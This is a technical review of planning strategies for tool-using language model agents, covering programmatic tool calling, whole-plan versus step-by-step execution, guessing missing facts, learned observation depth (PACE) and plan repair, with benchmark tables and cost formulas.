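Xu and colleagues describe one kind of task that their method suits poorly. In ALFWorld, a household simulation, an agent may have to put a vase in a safe without knowing which of about two dozen drawers, shelves and cabinets holds the vase. A plan written before looking has to include searching all of them, even if the vase is in the first one.

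### Programs as plans

In the current form of plan-then-execute, the model writes a program. Anthropic's developer guide *Programmatic tool calling* describes programs written in Python, with each tool available as a function. When the program reaches a tool call, it pauses while the developer's software runs the tool. The result goes to the program, and the model receives only the program's final output. Anthropic said it introduced the feature because with ordinary tool calls, the model has to run again each time, and intermediate results pile up in the prompt whether or not they are useful. In the guide's example, one program checks whether 20 employees kept to their budgets and returns only the names of those who overspent, which reduces hundreds of kilobytes of expense records to a few lines.

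Unlike a plain graph of calls, a program can react to results. It can open one drawer after another and stop when it finds the vase, which solves the ALFWorld problem. In the trip example, one line could end the program before the purchase if a meeting overlaps with the travel dates. The calendar would then affect what happens next even though the model never reads it. But the model has to anticipate each problem before seeing any results. A program that checks for overlapping meetings won't react to a calendar note that the client's office is closed that week.

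How much a program saves depends heavily on the task. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic found that programs cut input tokens by about 38% with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, scores also stayed the same, but costs rose by about 8% because writing and starting a program adds overhead. The guide recommends programs for many similar lookups and for large results that code can filter, and describes them as a weak fit when the model has to think about each result before making the next call.

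OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* makes a similar distinction for a version in which the model writes JavaScript. It recommends ordinary calls for searches in which each result should influence the next decision. It also recommends them by default for calls that change something, because they keep a clear point at which someone can approve the action. Under this advice, the trip agent could search for flights in a program but should buy the ticket with an ordinary call.

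*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that make tool calls with ordinary tool calls in 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The 309 test tasks came from BFCL, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Programs did at least as well in 11 of the models. The other three, all from OpenAI, often wrote line breaks incorrectly, so their code didn't run. Programs also worked better when a task needed very many calls. With ordinary calls, Claude Sonnet 5 began to omit some when a task required 70 to 72 at once, while its programs made all 100 in the largest test.

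Patel and colleagues also tested chains in which each call depends on the one before. On chains of 12 or more calls, programs were 18.8 percentage points more accurate. Over all chain lengths, seven models did at least as well with programs and seven did worse. The test is weak evidence about acting without observations, because the functions in the programs were stand-ins that only recorded their arguments. The model worked out each intermediate value from its own knowledge and wrote it into the next call. A model can work out the area of a square this way, but it would have to make up the price of a flight.

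*Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tested agents on office tasks and found that agents that wrote programs to call tools used fewer tokens than agents that made ordinary tool calls, with similar or slightly better results. Agents that worked only through shell commands did better than both and cost less than those that wrote programs. The paper recommends shell access where the operator can isolate the agent's machine, and programs where security rules limit the agent to an approved list of tools.

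### Whole plans against single steps

Otani and colleagues made the most careful comparison of whole plans with single steps. Their single-step agent read every result before writing the next call. Their whole-plan agent ran its plan until a call failed, then read the history and replanned the remaining steps (failure-triggered replanning). On the database questions, a call failed if it returned no valid result. Both agents had the same tools, the same ten worked examples and nearly identical instructions. Each could make up to 30 calls and retry up to eight times after failures.

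The researchers ran about 3,000 tasks three times each. Four of the five task sets contain questions about large knowledge graphs. For the fifth, they combined up to five HotpotQA questions into each task, to be answered by searching Wikipedia. They tested GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Qwen3-235B from Alibaba and Gemini-3-Flash from Google. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, first with whole plans and then with single steps. The last column shows how many times more input tokens the single-step agent used, as a range across the models.

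| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash | Input tokens, single step ÷ whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4 / 80.6 | 90.1 / 91.2 | 83.4 / 84.8 | 90.8 / 87.0 | 2.7–4.7 |
| GrailQA | 72.5 / 72.6 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 84.5 / 69.1 | 1.6–3.6 |
| WebQSP | 75.1 / 72.9 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 79.9 | 3.1–3.7 |
| GraphQ | 53.5 / 54.0 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 74.9 / 57.7 | 1.3–3.5 |
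| Combined HotpotQA | 57.2 / 60.4 | 60.5 / 59.3 | 51.7 / 61.5 | 54.5 / 51.9 | 1.4–1.9 |

In 17 of the 20 comparisons, the two agents finished within four percentage points of each other. Of the other three, the agent that ran whole plans won two, both with Gemini-3-Flash, and the agent that took single steps won one, with Qwen3 on HotpotQA.

The single-step agent typically used two to three times as many input tokens as the whole-plan agent. The ratio was highest on KQA Pro, where every prompt describes 27 tools, and lowest on HotpotQA, which has two. The whole-plan agent usually used more output tokens, which are far fewer than input tokens, because a whole plan is longer than a single call and the agent sometimes has to rewrite it. Otani and colleagues write that whole plans also saved output tokens for both reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, but their figures show this only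 for GPT-5-mini.

Single steps might work better than whole plans on more complicated questions. To test this, the researchers measured each question's depth, the longest chain of calls that depend on one another, and its breadth, the total number of calls divided by the depth. For example, "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" takes four calls. The agent looks up Google, looks up Instagram, finds Instagram's parent company and compares the two companies. The last three calls form the longest chain, so the depth is 3 and the breadth is 4/3.

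They then fitted a statistical model of success for each language model on three groups of questions: KQA Pro, the other three database sets together, and HotpotQA. Greater depth and breadth nearly always reduced accuracy, whichever way the agent planned. They also estimated whether planning in single steps changed the effect of depth or breadth. Of the 24 estimates, seven were statistically significant, and in six of these the added complexity hurt the single-step agent more.

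In the same analysis, at average depth and breadth, single steps had a significant advantage in three of the 12 combinations and whole plans in three others. So the paper's claim of no statistical evidence that single steps are better is too strong. The results do support the weaker claim that neither method was better overall.

### When the tools got worse

Otani and colleagues also tested the agents with weaker tools. In the main experiment, a matching step could correct inexact field names, so an agent that asked the database for "employees" could still get the field "employee_counts". The researchers removed this step, and for HotpotQA they cut the number of documents each search retrieved from ten to one. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, the changes in the two agents' accuracy differed by no more than about three percentage points.

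Three of the four exceptions involved Gemini-3-Flash, and in all three the single-step agent lost more than the whole-plan agent. On HotpotQA, the single-step agent lost 19.0 points and the whole-plan agent lost 6.5. In the fourth exception, GPT-5-mini on HotpotQA, the whole-plan agent lost 6.7 points while the single-step agent gained slightly.

Gemini seems to struggle with single steps largely because it repeats calls. After a failed call, it often sent exactly the same call again, although it had read the error. In the main experiment, the single-step agent repeated a call at least once in 29.3% of GrailQA tasks, 35.8% of GraphQ tasks and 45.5% of HotpotQA tasks. The whole-plan agent did so in 1.9%, 0% and 5.9%, respectively. When each search retrieved only one document, the single-step figure for HotpotQA rose to 66.9%.

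In one example, the agent had to find out whether the director John Schlesinger had also been a writer and producer. The single-step agent's searches failed, and it eventually repeated one of them verbatim. The whole-plan agent replanned after a failure, moved on to the other director in the question and came back to Schlesinger later with different wording. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to plan the rest of the task makes an agent reconsider its overall approach, so it is less likely to repeat itself. They did not test this explanation. An easy test would be to have the single-step agent write a full plan after each failure but run only the first step.

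Repeating calls did not always reduce accuracy much. GPT-5-mini repeated calls in 39.5% of HotpotQA tasks with single steps and 6.3% with whole plans, but its accuracy was only 1.2 points lower with single steps. The main difference was that it wrote more than twice as many output tokens with single steps.

The loops make the nearly equal results harder to interpret. An agent that reads an error and repeats the same call has not used what it observed, much like the agents in the experiments of Engländer and colleagues that found complete solutions and did not use them. Acting one step at a time may therefore have failed to do better partly because these models made poor use of what they saw. The researchers also had both agents write their calls as plain structured text instead of using providers' tool-calling interfaces, so the single-step agent may have been working in an unfamiliar format.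 A newer model that responds well to errors could gain more from looking at each result.

Qwen3's scores on HotpotQA, 61.5% with single steps and 51.7% with whole plans, suggest the same thing. GPT-4.1-mini also did better with single steps on this set, by 3.2 points, while the two reasoning models did slightly worse with them. Perhaps a model that thinks less before it answers writes weaker plans and so benefits more from reading results along the way. Searching text may also require more adjustment than querying a database, because the agent has to find a wording that retrieves the right page. These are guesses, since only four models were tested. Otani and colleagues expect that single steps may still be better for exploratory tasks.

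### Planning on guesses

Huang and colleagues studied this kind of task. Their conservative agents, which plan only on known facts, usually can't plan all the way to the goal, so they plan to an intermediate point, such as an unexplored room, and extend the plan from there. The aggressive agents guess the missing facts and plan to the goal. If an action is rejected, they replan from their current position.

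In Coin Collector, the agent must find its way through nine rooms to a coin. The researchers tested DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on 100 such problems. The table covers agents that wrote their plans directly and shows results per problem, averaged over the three models. These agents all solved at least 99% of the problems. The hints are statistics about which rooms usually connect, and the hybrids mix the two strategies.

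| Agent | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Aggressive, no hints | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Free hybrid, no hints | 1.47 | 3.89 |
| Fixed hybrid, no hints | 1.66 | 4.08 |
| Aggressive, with hints | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Free hybrid, with hints | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| Fixed hybrid, with hints | 1.05 | 2.87 |

With hints, the aggressive agent saved 1.84 model calls per problem (about 42%) but made 1.49 more failed attempts than the conservative agent. It was therefore the better choice only if avoiding a failed attempt was worth less than about 1.2 model calls. Without hints, it saved 0.58 calls but made 2.76 more failed attempts, so avoiding a failure had to be worth less than about a fifth of a call. This may well hold for rejected moves in a simulator, but it rarely holds for mistakes with real money or files.

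Without hints, the aggressive agent's failures rose from 1.9 on routes of two moves to 4.2 on routes of five or six. The conservative agent's calls rose from 3.1 to 6.6 over the same range because it had to observe each room on the way.

The roughly 40% saving also combines the effect of hints with the effect of committing to a whole route, because only the aggressive agents and the hybrids received hints. A conservative agent could have used the same statistics just to decide which door to try first, and might have saved some of the same calls. Huang and colleagues leave such an agent to future work, and they leave out planners such as FLARE that look ahead a few steps.

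In the household tasks the models received no statistics, but they could use common sense about, for example, where people tend to keep a teapot. With the aggressive strategy, DeepSeek-Flash needed 33% fewer calls and Qwen3.8-27B needed 38% fewer. Both solved nearly every problem with either strategy. The aggressive strategy again led to more failed attempts per problem, 2.8 compared with 1.3 for DeepSeek-Flash and 2.7 compared with 0.1 for Qwen3.8-27B. Gemini-3-Flash needed slightly more calls with the aggressive strategy, but it ran on only ten problems.

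Success rates varied much more among agents that wrote a formal description of the problem and left the planning to a separate program. In the household tasks, DeepSeek-Flash solved 75% with the aggressive strategy and 63% with the conservative one, while Qwen3.8-27B solved 26% and 30%. Many of these agents' errors had little to do with commitment. In Coin Collector, nearly all of DeepSeek-Flash's failures with the conservative strategy came from the model failing to update its own location in the description.

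The formal descriptions also show how strongly the models relied on probable hints. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes put a likely connection back into its description after observing that it did not exist. It contradicted information it already had 0.47 times per problem without hints and 0.79 times with them. Relying on the hints still helped overall, but Huang and colleagues did not test inaccurate hints, which could lead such an agent to repeat the same wrong guess.

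### Two ways to mix the strategies

The fixed hybrid starts aggressively and turns conservative after a set number of failed attempts. With hints, it made about 31% fewer failed attempts than the purely aggressive agent and needed about a third of a call more per problem. This rule makes sense when hints may be unreliable, because repeated failures are evidence that the agent's assumptions are wrong, but it helps only if the agent can tolerate the first few failures.

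The free hybrid lets the model decide whether to use only known facts or to fill in missing ones. With hints, it behaved almost exactly like the aggressive agent. Without them, it made about half as many failed attempts as the aggressive agent while making almost the same number of calls. So the models became more careful when they had less information, although Gemini-3-Flash did so less than the other two.

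The hybrids worked less reliably with formal descriptions. Without hints, DeepSeek-Flash's fixed hybrid failed more often than either strategy it combined, again mostly because the model lost track of which room it was in. Neither hybrid involves training, but a model can also learn how many steps to run before it looks.

### Missing values and missing routes

The two studies vary different kinds of commitment. Otani and colleagues vary how many steps the agent runs before looking again, while Huang and colleagues vary how much it guesses. A conservative agent may run several steps at once if it has already observed everything they depend on. An agent with a whole plan may also guess very little, because it can use placeholders for the unknown parts.

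Placeholders work well for most of the questions that Otani and colleagues used. An agent comparing the sizes of two companies doesn't know the numbers, but it knows which calls will produce them, and the same plan works whatever the numbers are. In Coin Collector, the missing facts determine which door the agent should take, and a placeholder can't stand for that choice. The agent has to guess, look, or write a program that tries the doors in turn. Running a whole plan therefore saves many calls when the task determines the steps or good hints let the model predict them, but few when the model has to guess the route.

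Mistakes also did little harm in both studies. A wrong database query changes nothing, so the agent can send another one, and a rejected move in Coin Collector leaves the agent where it was. Under these conditions, an agent that replans after failures can recover from most mistakes, so similar success rates are to be expected. A developer can use the results to estimate the overhead of looking more often, but not how much damage an agent might do by looking less.

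### Failures that nobody reports

Replanning only after a failure also requires the agent to detect the failure. In the experiment by Otani and colleagues, the degraded tools mostly returned empty results, which the whole-plan agent treats as failures. The experiment was not designed to test tools that return plausible wrong answers. If an agent searches for "Washington" and gets the state when it needs the president, the call succeeds and the agent carries out the rest of the plan with the wrong facts.

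Huang and colleagues measured something similar in Coin Collector, where the simulator follows the direction of a move and ignores the name of the room that the agent expects to reach. When the floor plan was hidden, a move succeeded but led to a different room from the one in the plan in 20% of the aggressive agents' planning rounds, counting those with and without hints. The agent continued with its plan, but in 805 of these 809 rounds the simulator rejected a later action, so the agent soon found out that something was wrong. The error came to light because a route planned from the wrong room usually runs into a wall, whereas an airline's booking system doesn't check bookings against the user's calendar.

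The trigger can also go off when nothing has failed. In Anthropic's system, a program stops waiting for a tool after about four minutes and reports an error, and the model typically tries the call again. Repeating a lookup is harmless, but if an airline takes five minutes to confirm a purchase, the agent could buy the ticket twice. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers to design tools so that a repeated call does not repeat an unsafe effect.

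## Can the number of unobserved steps be chosen for each situation?

An agent can decide at the start of each block how many steps to run before it reads the results, rather than letting failures determine when it looks. A good choice depends on how likely the next steps are to go wrong and how much work it takes to read the results, both of which change during a task. In one experiment, a small model trained to make this choice solved about ten percentage points more tasks than the same model with the best fixed number of steps. Larger models that were told to choose, but not trained to, often did worse than they did with a fixed number.

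### How errors add up

Suppose each step is right with probability $p$, regardless of earlier steps. A block of $h$ steps is then entirely right with probability $p^h$. At $p = 0.95$, this probability is 81% for four steps and 66% for eight. At $p = 0.99$, it is 92% for eight.

Real blocks can do worse than this. In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent on two puzzles and used an exact solver to check whether its blocks stayed on a shortest solution. Long blocks stayed on one less often than $p^h$, where $p$ is the agent's reliability on single moves. Later moves were therefore less reliable even when all the earlier ones were right, presumably because the agent had to work out the new positions without seeing the board.

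One of the puzzles was Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. In one example, the agent chooses four moves at once: left, left, left, up. It should have moved left only twice. The third move traps a box in a corner, and the agent spends its five remaining turns on a puzzle that can no longer be solved.

In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with tool calls. They gave 12 models the record of an unfinished task, including the results so far, and asked for the next one, two or three calls. Across 900 cases, every model was right less often when asked for more calls. Some decline is unavoidable, since a model that gets single calls right 90% of the time would get three independent calls right only 73% of the time. A language model judged the answers and nobody ran the calls, so the test measures how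 well a model predicts the next calls, not whether it can recover from errors.

The benchmark also shows that a model's error rate depends on how far the task has progressed and which tools are listed. Most of the open-weight models did best early in a task and got worse as the history grew, while GPT-5 did best in the middle. Irrelevant tools did more damage to long plans, which give the model more chances to pick the wrong tool. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools to the list, GPT-5's complete plans fell from 77.3% correct to 55.4%, and its predictions of the next few calls fell from 85.3% to 78.7%.

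### The best length for a block

A simple model with invented penalties illustrates the tradeoff between these errors and the penalty for looking. Let $L$ be the penalty for one look, $e$ the chance that a step goes wrong, and $D$ the penalty for each step the agent takes between an error and the next look. The model assumes that errors are rare enough to ignore the chance of two in one block.

An agent that looks once every $h$ steps pays $L/h$ per step for looking. If step $i$ goes wrong, the agent wastes the remaining $h - i$ steps. Adding this up over all positions gives an expected waste of $eD \cdot h(h-1)/2$ per block, so the cost per step is about

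$$C(h) = \frac{L}{h} + \frac{eD(h-1)}{2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2L}{eD}}$$

If a look costs 4 cents, a wasted step costs 10 cents and 5% of steps go wrong, the best length is four.

| Steps per block | Looking, cents per step | Waste, cents per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
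| 8 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

The agent doesn't need to find the exact optimum. Blocks of three or five steps have less than 5% more overhead than blocks of four. Because the best block length grows with the square root of the overhead per observation, that overhead has to quadruple before the best length doubles.

Adapting the length becomes worthwhile when the error rate varies a lot. Suppose half of an agent's steps are on an unfamiliar website, where 20% go wrong, and the other half fill in a standard form, where 1.25% do. The best length is two steps on the website and eight on the form. If the agent must use one length throughout, the best is three, at about 2.40 cents per step. If it knows which kind of work it is doing, it can switch between two and eight and pay 1.97 cents, or 18% less. A rule that often mistakes one kind of work for the other could easily lose this saving.

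The formula assumes that a look reveals every error and that all wasted steps are equally harmful. The second assumption fails badly if a wasted step buys a non-refundable ticket. The formula also treats $L$ as constant, but $L$ increases as the history grows because each look involves more text. This favours longer blocks late in a task, although a model that loses accuracy with a long history needs shorter ones.

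### Paying to observe

Researchers studied this problem long before language models. In *Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution*, Hansen (1994) pointed out that most work on plan execution assumed that an agent senses either after every action or never, although the most cost-effective strategy is likely to lie in between. His planner chooses how many actions to take before sensing again, based on the current state and the cost of sensing.

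Two years later, Hansen, Barto and Zilberstein, in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control*, showed how an agent can learn the intervals between observations by trial and error. Their agent's ordinary actions change the state without revealing it. To observe the state, the agent must use a separate sensing action, which leaves the state unchanged. Between observations, the agent remembers the last state it saw, $x$, and the actions it has taken since, $a_1, \ldots, a_k$. It learns a value for each such memory, which lets it judge when another unobserved action is better than sensing.

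The difficulty is that the number of possible memories grows exponentially with the length of the block. Hansen and colleagues cut it down with a rule. Let $G$ be the reward the agent expects to earn during the unobserved actions, $F$ the value of carrying on from there if it could then see the true state for free, and $V(x)$ the value of the best behaviour it has found from $x$. The agent stops exploring longer blocks when

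$$G + F \le V(x)$$

A free observation at that point is the best case for the agent, so if it would not improve on what the agent can already achieve, continuing without observing can't either. The researchers prove that an agent using this rule still learns an optimal policy.

In the paper's example, a robot crosses a small grid to a goal. Each move lowers its score by 4 and goes as intended 80% of the time, each look lowers the score by 1, and stopping on the goal adds 100. Under the best policy, the robot looks after two moves from some squares and after four from others. There are more than 64,000 possible memories with blocks of up to five actions, and more than 16 million with blocks of up to nine. Using the rule, the robot had to explore fewer than 1,000.

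In *Act-Then-Measure* (2023), the agent chooses an action at every step and whether to observe its result. The paper includes a case in which an agent values an unobserved action by its most likely outcome, and this estimate can be wrong by any amount. *Markov Decision Processes with Observation Costs* (Reisinger and Tam, 2025) optimises when to observe together with which actions to take. Anderson and Friedman published on this problem in 1977.

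These methods assume that each observation reveals the whole state, and the robot on the grid stored its learned values in a table with one entry per memory. A language model agent almost never sees the same history twice, so it needs a rule that carries over to new situations.

### Rules for when to look

A fixed depth is the simplest rule because it needs no extra components. The flat cost curve suggests that a fixed depth tuned to the task will often be good enough.

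Another option is to look when the world has changed enough. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, built an agent that rescues objects from simulated fires, floods and storms. A language model writes a list of objects to fetch, and ordinary code carries it out. The code compares the current situation with the one in which the model wrote the list and computes a staleness score:

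$$\text{staleness} = w_1 d_{\text{time}} + w_2 d_{\text{agent}} + w_3 d_{\text{objects}} + w_4 d_{\text{hazard}}$$

The four $d$ terms measure how much time has passed, how far the agent has moved, how many objects have changed (with more weight on valuable ones) and how much the hazard has changed. Each $w$ sets how much its term counts. When the score reaches a threshold, the agent discards the list and the model writes a new one.

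Time spent thinking reduced how much the model could save in these scenes because the fire kept burning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved 77% of the objects' value in the fire scenes when the simulation waited for it, but only 10% when it didn't. The model took about 13 seconds per decision and averaged only four actions per scene. Across all three hazards, the best ordinary language model agent saved 25% of the value and the agent with the stored list saved 40%. These figures compare whole agents, so they don't show how much the staleness rule contributed.

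The rule requires code that can monitor the world using few resources. It reduces the number of calls to the model but not the number of observations. It also detects only changes since the plan was made, so it would miss a plan that was wrong from the start, like the trip agent's plan, which conflicted with a meeting already in the user's calendar.

The agent can also look when it is unsure of its next action. A common measure of this uncertainty is the entropy of the model's action probabilities, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is zero when one action has probability 1 and highest when all actions are equally likely. The agent runs its block up to the first action whose entropy exceeds a threshold, then looks. This works only if entropy is high when the model is wrong, and a model that has miscounted its moves may still give a wrong action a probability near 1.

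Many robot policies face a similar choice, because they predict a chunk of small movements from one camera image and carry out part of it before the robot takes another image. Longer chunks make the motion smoother but the robot slower to react. *PACE* (2026), which stands for phase-aware chunk execution and is unrelated to the method of Li and colleagues, lets the robot replan where the predicted motion slows down markedly, since a slow point often separates two phases of a task. Without further training of the policy, it achieved higher average success on a simulated manipulation benchmark than both fixed lengths and other adaptive rules. It misses phase changes without a clear slow point, and it can't help if the policy keeps predicting the wrong movements. Tool calls involve no motion, so a language model agent would need some other sign that a phase has ended.

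### Learning the depth

Li and colleagues had the model learn the depth itself. Their agent, PACE, is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba that reads text and images. The model turns the history into a list of numbers, $z$, and two small added networks use it:

- The action decoder writes eight actions one after another, choosing each from a fixed list. The list has four moves for the puzzles and 5,698 commands for ALFWorld, the household simulation.
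- The depth head gives a probability to each of four depths: 1, 2, 4 and 8.

If the depth head picks two, the agent runs the first two actions, discards the other six and observes. The decoder doesn't know which depth the head has picked. The probability of choosing depth $h$ and actions $a^1, \ldots, a^h$ is therefore

$$\pi(h, a^{1:h} \mid x) = \pi^h(h \mid z) \prod_{j=1}^{h} \pi^a(a^j \mid z, a^{<j})$$

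The model first learned to imitate solved examples by predicting the next one, two, four or eight actions from every point in each solution. Reinforcement learning then trained the actions and the depth together. Each round of planning used one unit of a hard budget, $K$, however many actions followed. An attempt that ran out of budget earned no reward for success. The agent never saw $K$ or how much of it was left, so it could learn about the limit only through its failures.

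Li and colleagues support the idea with a proposition. Take an agent that always uses depth $h$. Suppose it reaches some situation $x^*$ with probability $\rho$, and using a different depth there, just once, would raise its chance of success by $\Delta$. An agent that makes only this change succeeds more often by exactly

$$\rho\Delta$$

If the agent reaches a situation in 30% of attempts, and changing the number of unobserved steps there raises its chance of success from 50% to 70%, overall success rises by six percentage points. The result is correct but nearly restates its premise, since adapting helps if some situation calls for a different number of steps. Experiments have to establish whether such situations are common and whether training can find them. The researchers express the same reservation about training.

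### What PACE gained

Li and colleagues tested PACE on Sokoban and a sliding-tile puzzle, on ALFWorld with familiar and new room layouts, and on short, medium and long tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. All the rules in the table control the same trained model. The researchers picked the best fixed depth, from one to eight, and the best entropy threshold after seeing the results, which favours both of those rules. Success rates are in percent.

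| Setting | Budget $K$ | Best fixed depth | Random depth | Entropy threshold | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puzzle | 15 | 45.3 | 35.9 | 37.5 | 60.9 |
| Sokoban | 6 | 32.8 | 15.6 | 29.7 | 35.9 |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 9 | 45.7 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 54.3 |
| ALFWorld, new | 9 | 38.5 | 40.2 | 35.0 | 48.7 |
| ScienceWorld, short | 6 | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.8 | 44.9 |
| ScienceWorld, medium | 9 | 58.2 | 54.5 | 47.3 | 69.1 |
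| ScienceWorld, long | 18 | 44.3 | 23.6 | 4.9 | 57.4 |

PACE beat the best fixed depth by 3.1 to 15.6 points, and it used fewer rounds of planning in every setting. The entropy rule never beat the best fixed depth.

The test sets seem to have been small. The paper doesn't state their sizes, but the percentages for Sokoban fit 64 puzzles, of which PACE solved 23 and the best fixed depth solved 21. A gap of two puzzles could easily be chance. The other percentages fit 64 sliding puzzles, 116 and 117 ALFWorld tasks, and 69, 55 and 61 ScienceWorld tasks, and PACE led by six to twelve tasks in each set. If these sizes are right, PACE solved 286 of 546 tasks overall (52%) and the best fixed depths solved 231 (42%). Most of the gaps would be weak evidence alone, but PACE led in all seven sets, and together the results are hard to attribute to chance.

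The choice of baseline raises a more serious doubt. Li and colleagues sensibly compare depths on one trained model, which keeps the source of the actions the same. But that model learned its actions while choosing its own depths, so forcing it to use a fixed depth may put it at a disadvantage. A model trained from the start at a depth of five might do better, but they don't report one. They do report results for the model before reinforcement learning. At its best fixed depth, it solved 48.4% of the sliding puzzles and 34.4% of the Sokoban puzzles, slightly more than the fully trained model solved at any fixed depth. PACE solved one more Sokoban puzzle than this earlier model.

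It is also unclear whether actions and depth should be trained together. When the researchers froze the action decoder during reinforcement learning, success fell by 14 to 16 points on the puzzles but rose by 3 to 8 points in all five text settings. Both versions chose their own depth, so the result weakens the case for this particular method but not for adaptive timing.

### How the budget lengthens the blocks

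The experiment is weaker evidence about agents that can observe as often as they like, because it limits each agent to $K$ rounds. An agent with a fixed depth of $h$ can therefore take at most $Kh$ actions. In the short ScienceWorld tasks, the agent gets six rounds, and the simulator's own solutions have a median length of 18 actions. An agent that observed after every action would run out of rounds a third of the way through a typical task, however well it chose its actions.

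This differs from the formula, which applies the same penalty to every look. Here the reward includes no penalty for looks within the budget, but the agent cannot look again once the budget is used up. The agent therefore has to average at least three actions per block on a typical short task, whether or not blocks of three are safe. The budget may also explain why the entropy rule solved only 4.9% of the long tasks, since an agent that looks whenever it is unsure can easily run out of looks.

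The depths that PACE chose fit this explanation. It picked a depth of eight in 62% of its decisions on Sokoban, which had a budget of six, and in 11% on the sliding puzzle, which had a budget of 15. If the danger of a mistake determined the depth, one would expect PACE to pick eight more often on the sliding puzzle, where every move can be reversed.

In both puzzles, the agent used longer blocks near the goal and shorter ones far from it. This may partly reflect good judgement, but an attempt ends as soon as the puzzle is solved, so an agent two moves from the goal loses nothing by choosing a block of eight moves.

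On the short ScienceWorld tasks, allowing more planning rounds helped more than better timing. When Li and colleagues doubled the budget from six rounds to twelve, the success rate with the best fixed depth rose from 34.8% to 58.2%. PACE reached 64.2%, so its lead shrank from ten points to six. Timing mattered more on the medium and long tasks. Doubling the budget raised the success rate with the best fixed depth by only four or five points, while PACE had gained 11 to 13 points within the original budget. On the long tasks, PACE's lead grew to 15 points with the larger budget. The researchers did not test the agent without a limit on planning rounds.

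Still, the budget can't explain all of the gain. On the medium tasks, PACE chose a depth of eight 83% of the time, yet it beat a constant depth of eight by 20 points. The occasional shorter block seems to have mattered a lot, although the researchers caution that they can't tell from their data which individual choices made the difference.

### Asking a model to choose

Training a depth head requires access to the model's weights, so a developer who uses a commercial model can only prompt it to choose a depth. Li and colleagues tried this with nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. In one condition, the prompt told the model to pick a depth of 1, 2, 4 or 8 each time. In the others, the prompt set one of those depths throughout.

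Letting models choose their own depth had mixed results. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 57.8% of the Sokoban puzzles when it chose its own depth and 43.8% at the best fixed depth. On the short ScienceWorld tasks, it solved 46.3% when it chose and 58.2% at the best fixed depth. Across 36 comparisons, one for each model in each of the four environments, free choice beat the best fixed depth in 10, tied in 5 and lost in 21. The best fixed depth is a demanding standard because nobody knows it in advance. Compared with running eight actions every time, free choice won 15 and lost 15.

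The prompts may explain part of this. The researchers did not tell the models about the observation budget in ALFWorld, and their sample prompt for Sokoban doesn't mention one. A model that isn't told its observations are limited has good reason to act in short blocks, and it then runs out of observations, whereas PACE was trained with the limit. Stating the budget in the prompt would be an easy follow-up experiment. The commercial models also ran at low reasoning effort, which left them less room to work out how many steps to take before observing again.

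The fixed-depth results show how much the right depth depends on the model. The table gives percentage success rates on ALFWorld with a budget of nine rounds.

| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.9 | 11.2 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48.1 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1 | 91.4 | 97.4 | 98.7 |

The weakest model did best with the shortest blocks, even though these gave it only nine actions per task. The stronger models gained from longer blocks, as the formula predicts for a low error rate. PACE, built on the weakest of the three models, reached about 50%. For a developer with a limited number of model calls, a better model would probably help far more than a better rule for when to observe.

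Good average performance doesn't help on a task where the agent checks its observations at the wrong point. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent must test whether an apricot conducts electricity, then put it in the yellow box if it does or the purple box if it doesn't. An agent with a fixed depth of eight planned to connect the apricot to a battery and a light bulb, look at the bulb and put the apricot in the yellow box, all in one block. All five connections failed because the commands didn't name the terminals. The bulb stayed dark, but the agent still put the apricot in the yellow box, and it failed the task with 15 of the 18 rounds unused.

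The agent could have made many more observations but needed only one, between the test and the answer. A rule based on the average error rate can't identify that point, because the right point depends on which step uses which result. In the trip plan, it comes right after the calendar check.

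## How much of the old plan should survive a new observation?

Once the trip agent has found the clash in the calendar, it has to decide what to do with the three remaining steps of its plan: the hotel, the ticket and the email. It can keep them unchanged, which is the right response to most observations but here means buying a ticket the user can't use. It can change only what the clash affects, for instance by moving the trip to the following week. Planning researchers call this plan repair. Or it can discard the remaining steps and plan again from the current state, which might lead to a different route or a video call instead of a trip.

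### Counting the changes

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argue that a new plan should stay close to the old one where possible. They call this closeness plan stability, and they measure it by counting the actions that appear in one plan but not the other. If $\pi$ is the rest of the old plan and $\pi'$ is the new plan, the distance between them is

$$D(\pi, \pi') = |\pi \setminus \pi'| + |\pi' \setminus \pi|$$

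The first term counts the actions the agent dropped and the second counts the actions it added. If an action occurs several times, each occurrence counts. A smaller distance means a more stable plan.

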